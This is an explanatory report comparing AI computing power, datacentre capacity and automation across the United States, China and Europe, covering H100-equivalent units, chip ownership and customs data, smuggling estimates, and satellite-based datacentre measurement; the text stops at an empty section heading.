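# AI computing power, datacentres and automation in the United States, China and Europe, with forecasts to the early 2030s

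## What is being compared, and in what units

Compute is computing capacity suited to training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors built for that work, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. The United States has most of the world's compute, and China and Europe have far less. China leads in factory automation, installing most of the world's new industrial robots, while Europe's share is shrinking.

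The size of these gaps depends on what is measured. A gigawatt of datacentres in one country can provide several times as much computing power as a gigawatt in another, and the same site can be counted under different countries according to its owner, location or customers. Many of the published figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip sales and datacentre capacity from company accounts, building permits and satellite images. Other publications often reuse its numbers, so reports that agree are not always independent evidence.

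### From chip plant to user

Nvidia designs AI chips but does not manufacture them. It sends its designs to a foundry, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes virtually every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A finished chip needs three scarce inputs, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks separately: the silicon wafers that carry the processor's circuits, the packaging that joins processor and memory, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. The leading HBM makers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. A shortage of any one input limits how many chips can be made.

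Assemblers build the chips into servers along with ordinary processors, storage and network equipment. Operators then install the servers in a datacentre with cooling, backup generators and a grid connection. An AI datacentre, unlike one for general cloud computing and storage, is filled mainly with AI chips. Simple counts of datacentres do not distinguish between the two. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 datacentres in the United States in 2025, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, but cautions that the counts do not capture size or computing capacity.

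There is also a delay between the sale of a chip and its first use. Chip companies book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that installation can take further weeks or months. A chip sold in the autumn may not be in use until the new year.

AI developers use chips for research, training and inference, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* adds up all three. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference means running the finished model, such as to answer a question or write a program. Research includes the experiments that come before a large training run, and it takes a great deal of compute. In a comparison of three companies, Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a small share of spending on research and development compute. Experiments leave chips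 idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending. A country with just enough chips for one large training run would have far fewer than a leading developer uses.

A national total also does not show how much computing power goes into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Google and Meta also run their advertising and recommendation systems on AI chips, and cloud companies rent chips to many other customers.

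### H100-equivalents and IT power

Because AI chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. It expresses any chip's on-paper processing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its 8-bit computing rate divided by the H100's. 8-bit is the short number format in which, as far as Epoch AI can tell, developers do most frontier training. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) rates Amazon's Trainium2 at about two thirds of an H100 and Google's old TPU v3 at 6%.

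Raw chip counts are easy to get wrong. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put sales of the company's Blackwell generation at six million GPUs. As You and colleagues point out, he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, and the usual count would be three million. Nvidia's data sheets also tend to quote a speed twice what most workloads can use, so Epoch AI halves the quoted speed before converting.

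The H100-equivalent leaves out memory and networking, which can matter as much as arithmetic when a model is serving users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that world capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore differ a good deal in how many users they can serve.

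The other common measure is electrical power, in megawatts or gigawatts. IT power is the amount that a datacentre's computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI distinguishes four levels of power, each including the one before: the chips, the servers, all the IT equipment, and the whole facility with cooling and lighting. For Nvidia's GB200 servers, IT power is about 1.74 times the rated power of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that facility power is 20% to 50% higher than IT power.

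Confusing these levels can lead to errors of more than a factor of two. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI chips at 11.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and the datacentres needed to run them at 29.6 gigawatts. All these figures are capacities, and average consumption is lower, typically 60% to 80% of the maximum at the sites that Epoch AI follows.

Equal gigawatts do not mean equal compute either. Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, each have one gigawatt of IT power. Each of Northland's newer chips needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, and does the work of 2.5 H100s. Each of Southland's chips needs only 1 kilowatt but does the work of half an H100.

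| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1 GW | 1 GW |
| IT power per chip | 2 kW | 1 kW |
| Number of chips | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 1,250,000 | 500,000 |

Southland has twice as many chips as Northland, the same power and 40% of the compute. If the gigawatt were facility power and Southland's cooling were less efficient, with an overhead of 40% against Northland's 20%, Southland would have about 34% of Northland's compute. Northland's compute per gigawatt is realistic. Epoch AI estimated about 255,000 H100-equivalents on 206 megawatts of IT power at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in March 2026, or 1.24 million per gigawatt.

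### Owning, hosting, using and governing

Published figures on "American" or "Chinese" compute use at least four different criteria: who owns the chips, where they are, who uses them, and whose law governs them. At the Abilene datacentre in the United States, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Location is the easiest to establish. Epoch AI identifies the country for all 96 datacentres in its database, the chip owner for 86 and the user for 71, though some of these identifications are not certain.

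Ownership figures usually assign chips to countries by the nationality of the company that owns them. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's, wherever the datacentre is. Counting by location gives different national shares. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the share that has ended up in China since 2022 at about 10%, based on customs records and domestic production. The gap between the two figures does not show how much the definition matters, because they also differ in period and method, and the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips.

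Use is harder to determine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not establish who uses it, because customers can reach many of these systems remotely through cloud services. Sometimes it is unclear who counts as the user. When Amazon or Microsoft offers a developer's model to its own cloud customers, the developer earns money from the chips but may be unable to move them to other work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether those chips belong in the developer's total.

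A state can claim legal authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked at how often these claims overlap in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. American firms ran 18% of the 775 sampled projects outside the United States, accounting for 48% of the money invested. These figures are rough because data collection stopped in late 2024, investment is only a proxy for computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify the operator for more than a third of the investment. The figures also describe operators, who may not own the chips. Still, they show that a datacentre may be subject to a foreign government's authority as well as that of the country it is in.

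Suppose an American cloud company fills a datacentre near Dublin with its own chips and rents them to a software firm in Munich. The compute is American by ownership, Irish (and so part of the EU's total) by location, and German by use. Ireland and the EU can regulate the site because it is on their territory, and the US government can give orders to the company because it is American. Both sides could make legal claims in a dispute, but Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim is not the same as control, and that much depends on enforcement, treaties and what the company chooses to do.

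### Stocks and yearly additions

A stock is everything in place at a given date, and an addition is what arrives during a period. In compute the two are unusually close in size because growth has been so fast. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data, puts cumulative world capacity at 6.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 17.1 million a year later. About 60% of the stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. A region that bought nothing that year would have lost about 60% of its share of world capacity, even if it had kept all its existing chips running.

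The same series rises by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth. Missing data is a more likely explanation than a collapse in sales, since Nvidia's financial quarters do not match the calendar and You and colleagues flag periods only partly covered by company accounts. Their totals also do not explicitly deduct retired chips, so "stock" here means chips sold to date.

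### What "Europe" covers

Sources differ on whether "Europe" includes the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU. EU programmes and statistics normally start from the 27 member states. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection that counts AI datacentres of 10 megawatts or more, includes Norway and the United Kingdom. It gives Norway 9% of European capacity in 2031, so an EU total from the same data would be at least 9% smaller. It also calls France, Norway and Germany the largest "compute owners" of 2031, but its database lists sites in Europe, and the shares seem to describe where datacentres will be located rather than who will own them.

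Stanford HAI also defines Europe more broadly than the EU, at least when counting AI models. It lists two notable models for Europe in 2025, which matches its count of one for France and one for the United Kingdom.

### Automation capacity

Automation capacity means both robots in factories and AI in business use, which can't be added together because they have no common unit. Industrial robots have three standard measures. Robot installations are the robots newly put to work in a year. The operational stock is the estimated number of robots working at a given date. Robot density is the number working per 10,000 manufacturing employees.

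Robot installations, stock and density don't always rise together or rank countries in the same order. A country that starts the year with 100,000 robots, installs 10,000 and scraps 4,000 ends it with a stock of 106,000. If it has five million manufacturing workers, its density is 212 robots per 10,000 workers. If half a million of those workers then lose their jobs, density rises to about 236 without any new robots. A large country can also lead the world in installations and stock while a small one with a few car plants has a higher density.

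The usual evidence on AI in business comes from surveys that ask firms whether they use it. These surveys count a firm where one department is trying a chatbot the same as a firm that has automated its invoicing. They also don't show where the compute is. A factory in Stuttgart can use models running in Virginia, so a region can automate much of its office work with little compute of its own, as long as it keeps its access to compute elsewhere.

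### Chronology

Export controls are government rules that restrict the sale of chips, chipmaking tools or AI services abroad. The first American controls on China's computing industry targeted chipmaking equipment and particular companies, including Huawei in 2019. In October 2022, according to Epoch AI, the Commerce Department extended the controls to all advanced chips with certain characteristics, and it later tightened them. Nvidia and AMD designed weaker chips for the Chinese market to fit the rules. New controls in April 2025 restricted AMD's version, the MI308. Late that year, Nvidia obtained a licence to sell its H200 in China.

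In 2025 the European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, in which it argues for datacentres and cloud services on European soil on grounds of sovereignty. The EU's AI investment plans from that year include AI gigafactories, its name for publicly supported AI datacentres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the state's economic priorities, runs from 2026 to 2030.

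## What chip records show about who holds AI computing power

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so estimates of who holds them begin with the accounts of the companies that sell them. Epoch AI keeps one dataset of chip sales, another that divides those sales among owners, and, since October 2026, a third that uses customs records to estimate which countries the chips reached. The 5% share for China mentioned earlier comes from the ownership data, and the 10% share comes from the customs data. Neither dataset's headline results give a separate figure for Europe.

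### From company accounts to chip counts

Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else but rarely says how many. Epoch AI estimates the number from Nvidia's quarterly accounts. It starts with Compute revenue, which covers chips and servers but not most networking equipment, and came to $102.3 billion in the financial year to January 2025. It subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's comments on its quarterly results, and divides each model's revenue by an average price.

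For example, Nvidia had about $11 billion of revenue from its new Blackwell chips in the quarter to January 2025. Epoch AI puts the price of a Blackwell in its usual server configuration at $33,000 to $42,000, so the revenue corresponds to roughly 260,000 to 330,000 chips. Epoch AI then converts the count into H100-equivalents.

The price is the least certain part of this. Press and analyst reports put an H100 between $20,000 and $40,000, and some don't specify whether the figure is for the chip alone or its share of a complete server. Nvidia sells both chips and servers, and part of its server revenue pays for other components. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to account for this.

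Nvidia's own shipment figures provide the one good check on the result. Its chief executive said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells by October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals are within 3% of each other, but the model has about 15% fewer Blackwells, each of which has more computing power than a Hopper. If Nvidia's figures are right, the model slightly understates the world's total computing power and therefore slightly overstates China's share, because the chips Nvidia legally sold to China were older or weaker.

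Epoch AI needs more steps to estimate the number of Google's TPUs, which Google buys from Broadcom, a chip designer that oversees their production. It estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's earnings, then divides that by a price calculated from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It estimates AMD's chip numbers much as it does Nvidia's. Amazon has disclosed volumes for its Trainium2 chip, and the Chinese designer Cambricon gives total unit sales in its annual report. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates. Huawei is now the largest source of AI compute in China, so the Chinese total depends on some of the weakest evidence in the dataset.

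### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI divides chip sales among owners using analysts' estimates, company disclosures, capital spending and its own study of large datacentres. In April 2026 it calculated that the five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, around a quarter of the total, and its own TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of them.

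Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling. This count covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs are equivalent to between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100s, and the uncertainty in that estimate is larger than the total counted for China.

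Export controls explain much of the fall. While Nvidia could legally sell chips designed for the Chinese market, they made up around 15% of its sales, but the later ones were slow. The H20, which Nvidia sold in China from February 2024 until the American restrictions of April 2025, is the clearest case. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which is mainly about smuggling, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, and they add up to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That comes to some $80,000 per H100-equivalent, at a time when an H100 itself cost perhaps $25,000 to $32,000. Chinese customers were paying nearly three times as much for the same arithmetic. (The comparison leaves out memory, which may have mattered more to buyers who wanted to serve users than to train models.)

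The United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. With legal Nvidia sales halted, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, at least according to chip records.

Companies other than the five hyperscalers and those in China own about 24% of world AI compute. That share includes xAI, with about 3% of the world total, American cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and every owner in Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf. European companies must own well under 20%, but the ownership data do not give a more precise figure. Many of the chips in European datacentres belong to American companies and count as American here.

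### Where the chips went

The AI chips that stay in a country should equal its imports plus its domestic production, minus its exports. Using customs and production data in this way, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Trade records are an awkward way to track AI chips, as four economists at the US Federal Reserve explain in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026). Most international trade data use six-digit product codes, which mix AI equipment with other goods. The United States has a longer code for GPUs alone, but imports under it are far smaller than TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply. This is probably because GPUs usually cross the border inside graphics cards and servers, which have their own codes.

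De Soyres and colleagues therefore added up three codes that cover servers, the boards that go into them, and parts such as graphics cards. Combining the codes also avoids the problem of countries classifying the same goods differently. The United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade with the other in July 2025 under the three codes combined, but American officials put most of it under the code for servers, while Taiwanese officials put more of it under the other two. The total still includes some ordinary computers and leaves out AI products that are recorded under other codes.

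Mexico's imports of this equipment have grown quickly, much of it from Taiwan, because Mexican plants assemble servers for the American market. Counting imports alone would attribute to Mexico compute that ends up in Texas or Virginia. Customs records are also in dollars, and as the H20 shows, a dollar spent in China bought much less compute than a dollar spent in the United States. Analysts therefore have to convert the value of trade into chips and then into H100-equivalents, which again depends on uncertain prices.

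The American share of new compute has grown. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch AI's import results up to June 2026, puts it at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The newsletter also puts China's share at 18% of the world's chips but less than 10% of the compute. The average chip that went to China therefore had little more than half the processing power of the average chip worldwide.

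The customs results put Europe's share at no more than about 18%, which is what the American and Chinese shares leave for the rest of the world, including the Gulf states, Japan and Southeast Asia. The Federal Reserve study suggests that Europe has been falling behind. EU imports under the three codes had grown only slightly over the few years to July 2025, while world imports had more than doubled since 2024. The European total includes ordinary servers, which may obscure some growth in AI equipment but are unlikely to obscure growth on the American scale.

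Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, estimates the EU's share of world AI computing capacity in 2026 at about 5% and the United States' share at around 78%. *Tomorrow's market today*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations, cites these figures without explaining Bruegel's method or naming the unit. It also doesn't specify whether the 5% refers to chips that European companies own or to chips located in Europe. The difference could be large, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold around 70% of the region's cloud market.

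The 5% figure for Europe is compatible with the customs results, since it falls well within the 18% left for the rest of the world. Bruegel's American figure also matches the 78% of new compute that went to the United States in the first half of 2026, but this may be a coincidence, because one is a share of all existing capacity and the other a share of six months' supply. Without knowing the method behind it, readers can use the European figure as a rough guide to size but can't reliably compare it with, say, China's 5%.

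### How much compute reached China illegally

The ownership data leave out chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. In April 2026, Epoch AI separately estimated that these chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At that median estimate, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of all compute in China, and at the top of the range, more than half.

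Epoch AI made the estimate twice, from different evidence. One version starts with chips that went missing outside China. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege that chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s were diverted. Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and for chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases. It assumed that known cases make up about a quarter of the total, with a range of 10% to 80%. This version gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

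The assumption about undiscovered cases matters most, and no direct evidence supports it. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The evidence from known cases is also narrow, since two of them account for nearly 90% of the compute. One is the American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. It concerns $2.5 billion of hardware but explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other rests on press reports about a Singaporean cloud company.

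The other version starts with the grey market inside China. Epoch AI estimated that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, and that a typical seller handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It multiplied the two figures, then raised the result to allow for buyers who did not use a reseller. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two medians are fairly close, but the combined range is probably too narrow. Epoch AI averaged the simulated results from the two versions, which narrows the range because errors in one tend to cancel errors in the other. That works well when the errors are independent, but these probably aren't, because the two versions share some cases and both rely heavily on investigative journalism.

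Other estimates are of a similar size. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent models. The estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Zakaria started from the think tank's 2024 figure, and Epoch AI modelled its market estimate on the same work.

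Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Isabel Juniewicz, who also wrote the smuggling report, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on the same mix of chips as the hardware in the Supermicro case, it would account for about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over a quarter of the median estimate.

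Such a gap can have innocent causes. For example, one country's officials may class goods as servers while the other's class them as something else. But the gap is large for a trade of this size, and it is consistent with the indictments.

### Why China's share ranges from 5% to over 10%

Smuggling could explain most of the difference between the ownership and customs figures. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide roughly 3% of the world's compute. The world total already includes these chips, because Nvidia sold them, so reassigning them to China raises its share from just over 5% to a little over 8%. The low and high ends of the smuggling range give China a share of about 6% to 12%, which includes the customs figure of about 10%.

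This only works if the customs method picks up smuggled chips. The Malaysian comparison suggests that some of them appear in Chinese import records, but how many is uncertain. Location also explains some of the difference, because a count by country includes chips that foreign companies run in China. The dates probably narrow the difference, because the customs figures run to June 2026, six months past the end of the ownership figures, and the United States took an even larger share of new supply in those months.

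China's share rises again when measured in gigawatts, because its chips do less computing per watt. Suppose China has 5% of the world's H100-equivalents and 11.5% of its AI datacentre power. Both figures can be true if a gigawatt in China provides about 40% as much compute as a gigawatt elsewhere, the same ratio as between Southland and Northland in the earlier example. The H20 shows how this could happen. At about $12,000 each, $18 billion buys 1.5 million H20s, so each one counts as roughly 0.15 of an H100. If an H20 draws even half the power of an H100, it provides less than a third of the compute per watt.

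The 40% figure may be too low, because the 5% leaves out smuggled chips, while a count of datacentre power would presumably include the sites where they run. If both counts included smuggled chips, China would have about 8% of the compute and 11.5% of the power, and a Chinese gigawatt would provide about two thirds as much compute as one elsewhere. Chinese shares in gigawatts and in H100-equivalents therefore shouldn't appear in the same ranking, even when they have the same date.

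The absolute numbers agree better than the percentages. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to a little under 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave a total of about 2.8 million in April 2026, but this includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. ChinaTalk then put those chips at more than a third of the total, so its estimate without them would be under 1.9 million.

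ChinaTalk also estimated the total from the compute that China would need to train and run its models, and got nearly the same figure, but it claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. Even 2.8 million is not large by current American standards. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

| Source | Estimate | Unit | Date | What it counts |
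|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership | Five US hyperscalers: 71% | H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | Chips they own, in any country |
| Epoch AI, ownership | Chinese companies: just over 5% | H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | Chips they own, without smuggled or rented ones |
| Epoch AI, customs | US: 72%; China: about 10% | Computing power | 2022 to mid-2026 | Chips that ended up in the country, including Chinese-made ones |
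| Banyan Hill, from Epoch AI | US: 78% | Computing power | First half of 2026 | New supply only |
| Banyan Hill, from Epoch AI | China: 18% | Number of chips | 2022 to mid-2026 | Chips of any speed |
| Bruegel, cited by ECFR | EU: about 5%; US: about 78% | Not stated | 2026 | "AI computing capacity" |
| Epoch AI, smuggling | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | H100-equivalents | To end of 2025 | Chips smuggled into China |
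| ChinaTalk | China: about 2.8 million | H100-equivalents | April 2026 | Legal, smuggled, home-made and remotely used chips |

### Rented, idle and untracked chips

Neither the ownership data nor the customs data count the compute that a country's companies rent abroad toward that country's total. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put rented compute at about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026. The newsletter's April estimate was more than a third, but it had since changed its model, so the drop does not mean that Chinese companies were renting less. Rented chips matter most for advanced work, because they tend to sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that a third of China's supply of compute that could train the most advanced models is rented.

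That supply may now shrink. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to any datacentre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. Existing providers have ninety days to obtain one. The rule does not currently cover datacentres in the United States, and ChinaTalk doubts whether the department will enforce it.

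European companies also rent a great deal of computing power, mostly from American cloud providers. Chip records don't separate the machines that serve European customers from a provider's other machines, so they can't show how much computing power Europe uses.

The records also count a chip the same whether or not it is in use. Some of the oldest chips may already be out of service, since Epoch AI thinks chips typically last three to six years and its Nvidia figures go back to 2022, but these make little difference to the totals. Chips that stand idle or run well below their rated speed could matter more, though sales and customs data don't cover either. Epoch AI cautions that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their performance in practice, in which case the H100-equivalent figures overstate China's home-made compute.

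Finally, the sales data cover only certain brands. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Epoch AI has since added Cambricon. The data omit chips from other designers and Nvidia's gaming cards, which some AI developers use. Omitting the smaller Chinese designers probably makes China's share look too low, because buyers who cannot get Nvidia's best chips have more reason to try these designers' chips. Omitting any chips that other American companies design for their own use would make it look too high.

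## What site observation shows about AI datacentres

Chip records don't show where many chips are running, or whether they are running at all. Researchers can partly answer both questions by looking at datacentres from above. Epoch AI compiles a public directory of AI datacentres, largely from satellite images. At the end of November 2026, it covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. A site can be one building or a campus of several, usually within 10 kilometres of each other.

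The directory is better for comparing sites than for comparing countries. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that it covered 46% of the world's AI compute in early December, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are American. Epoch AI looks mainly for datacentres that opened in 2024 or later and will reach about 100 megawatts, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Country shares calculated from the directory would therefore depend heavily on where the researchers had looked.

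### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI learns of most sites through company announcements, news reports and other databases, then searches for them in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had datacentres in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, the researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Three features together distinguish an AI datacentre from a warehouse or a factory: large cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Substations are harder to spot in China, where they are often indoors.

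Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a guide to the power. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans, and estimates their capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which the model converts to 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit for the site gives almost exactly the same figure.

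Most sites can't be checked this exactly. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's estimate. Where Epoch AI had another reference, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, though Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

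The worst errors come from misidentifying the cooling equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much. Amazon's standard datacentres are easy to underestimate because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

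Permits and company statements help catch such mistakes. In the United States, a datacentre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists their number and size. Generator capacity often matches the site's peak power, but some of the largest AI datacentres now have much less backup. Permits also describe plans, which can change, and in many countries they are not online. For each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

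The last step is to estimate the number of chips from the site's power. If a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, Epoch AI can calculate both power and compute from that number, which it considers more reliable. Usually it has to divide the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and network. This requires guessing the type of chip from what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier. Many site estimates therefore depend on the same chip records as the ownership figures, so the two aren't fully independent checks.

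Some researchers have doubted that this can work. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that chip numbers, chip types and power use are difficult to extract from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that no satellite can see a chip indoors, but argues that images can still verify construction and give a broad idea of capacity. It compares images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with the companies' announcements, and finds inconsistencies. (Its author had worked on Epoch AI's directory, so this is not quite an outside verdict.)

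### Colossus 2 and Horinger

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is unusually well documented. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns the chips and shares the site with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. SpaceX disclosed the number of chips and their power in the filing for its stock-market listing: 110,000 Nvidia chips on 210 megawatts, then another 110,000 on 220 megawatts, and then at least 220,000 more on over 400 megawatts.

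Together that makes at least 440,000 chips on about 830 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes the filing's "compute power" to mean server power alone and adds 14% for other IT equipment, which gives 946 megawatts. If the filing already included that equipment, the estimate would be about 14% too high. Images from June 2026 don't settle the question, because they suggest that the cooling equipment could support roughly 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines about 900, both between 830 and 946. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the site had 1.112 million H100-equivalents.

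Huawei's datacentre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has no comparable filing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks it building by building in satellite images. Spinning fans leave coloured streaks in the images, and working cooling towers can give off visible water vapour. In March 2026, one building had cooling towers but no vapour above them, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI didn't count it as running at full capacity. By May, the fans showed streaks and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI counted the building as running at full capacity. A third building followed in August, bringing the site to an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts.

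The Spanish technology site Xataka, reporting Epoch AI's research in *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, says Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch AI based these numbers partly on Huawei's chip sales. The article gives a figure of 286 megawatts for four densely cooled buildings, three of them operating, compared with 304 megawatts for the substation and 230 for the generators.

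Epoch AI also assumes that some racks are empty, so it reaches 170 megawatts by multiplying the buildings' capacity by 76%, the reported occupancy rate for the Horinger New Area. If Huawei had filled every rack in the three working buildings, the site would have about 224 megawatts and 107,000 H100-equivalents.

The two sites can be compared for early November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still had Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts then, so the figure of 1.112 million H100-equivalents also still applied. Horinger had 18% of its power and 7% of its compute:

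Colossus 2: 1,112,000 ÷ 946 = about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt

Horinger: 81,000 ÷ 170 = about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt

A megawatt at Colossus 2 provides about 2.5 times as much compute as one at Horinger, because the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 do about 3.5 times as much work for some 40% more power. Each takes about 2.15 kilowatts of IT power and does the work of 2.5 H100s, while a chip at Horinger takes about 1.5 kilowatts and does the work of 0.7 of an H100.

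This difference in efficiency comes mostly from the rated speed and power of the chips that Epoch AI believes are in the datacentres, not from satellite measurements. Xataka also cites a 2.5-fold advantage for Nvidia's latest chips from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, but any calculation from similar chip specifications would give a similar answer.

The difference in size is more certain. If the power estimate for Horinger is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site has between 58,000 and 113,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% to 10% of Colossus 2's computing power. Even if Horinger's true power were twice the estimate, the share would be about 15%.

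The 7% figure, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also gives, was soon out of date. By the end of November, Colossus 2 had grown to 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and the ratio of Horinger to Colossus 2 had fallen to 5.5%. Epoch AI expected a fourth building at Horinger to start operating in late December, which would bring the ratio back to 7%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, had come close on Colossus 2, projecting 1.4 million H100-equivalents for 2026.

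Epoch AI also publishes capital costs of $6.4 billion for Horinger and $35.8 billion for Colossus 2 in early November. These figures don't show how Chinese and American prices compare, because the cost model applies the same $38 billion per gigawatt to every site.

### Other sites, including one in Europe

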